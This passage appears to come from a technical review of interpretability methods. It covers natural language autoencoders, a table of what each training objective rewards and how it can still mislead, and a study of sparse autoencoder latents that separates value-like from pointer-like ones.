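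Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests closer to auditing. The model, Qwen3-8B, usually identified a writer's native language or a book's period more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the original text, so the descriptions contained some information that the model had trouble reporting. All the test scores improved during the first 100 of 500 training steps. Some then fell while reconstruction kept improving, including the scores for identifying a book's period and for naming a plausible method behind a mathematical answer.

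In one test, the verbaliser had to say whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which depends on what the model would have done without the hint. Scores didn't improve after the first 100 steps, or when the verbaliser received activations from more layers and earlier tokens. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

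They also rewarded true claims about the input and penalised false ones. Doing this for only the last 50 training steps made these claims substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout made the descriptions vague. The reward cannot be applied in the same way to claims about the model's reasoning, because nobody knows which of those are true.

### Where causal relevance and human meaning part

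Each objective sets its own standard of success, and a result can meet that standard perfectly and still mislead.

| Method | What training rewards | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end autoencoder | The same predictions | The network reaches them by another route |
| Transcoder | The same layer outputs | The latents compute them differently |
| Unsupervised steering vector | A large change in a later layer | The network never normally uses the direction |
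| Parameter decomposition (VPD) | The same predictions without unimportant components | Nobody can describe the remaining components |
| Predictive concept decoder | Accurate prediction of the text | The network doesn't use the information |
| Natural language autoencoder | The same activation | The text is false |

The first four concern the network's behaviour or internal computation, and people have to interpret the results afterwards. Natural language autoencoders start from human language, which leaves people to find out whether the network uses what the text describes.

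A latent that is understandable and causally important may still not have one predictable effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They used three types of autoencoder on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They distinguish *value-like* latents, which are tied to stable information such as a city's country, from *pointer-like* latents, which are tied to an operation such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt.

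Few latents of either kind had the same effect everywhere. Removing value-like latents more often had structured effects, but these usually varied along several directions. The effects of removing pointer-like latents were mostly scattered, as one would expect of copying, because the word to copy keeps changing. Suppose removing a copying latent always lowers the correct word's score by 2, and the correct word is different in each of 1,000 prompts. The average effect on each of those words is only −0.002, even though the latent matters in every prompt.

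The comparison is uneven because the researchers chose the value-like latents through interventions, but began their search for pointer-like latents with those active just before the answer. They also had thousands of value-like latents and at most 78 pointer-like ones for any one task. Still, the result is a problem for methods that judge a latent by the words it promotes, including some used to select latents for steering. These methods could discard a latent that performs the same operation on every prompt, because the operation produces a different word each time.
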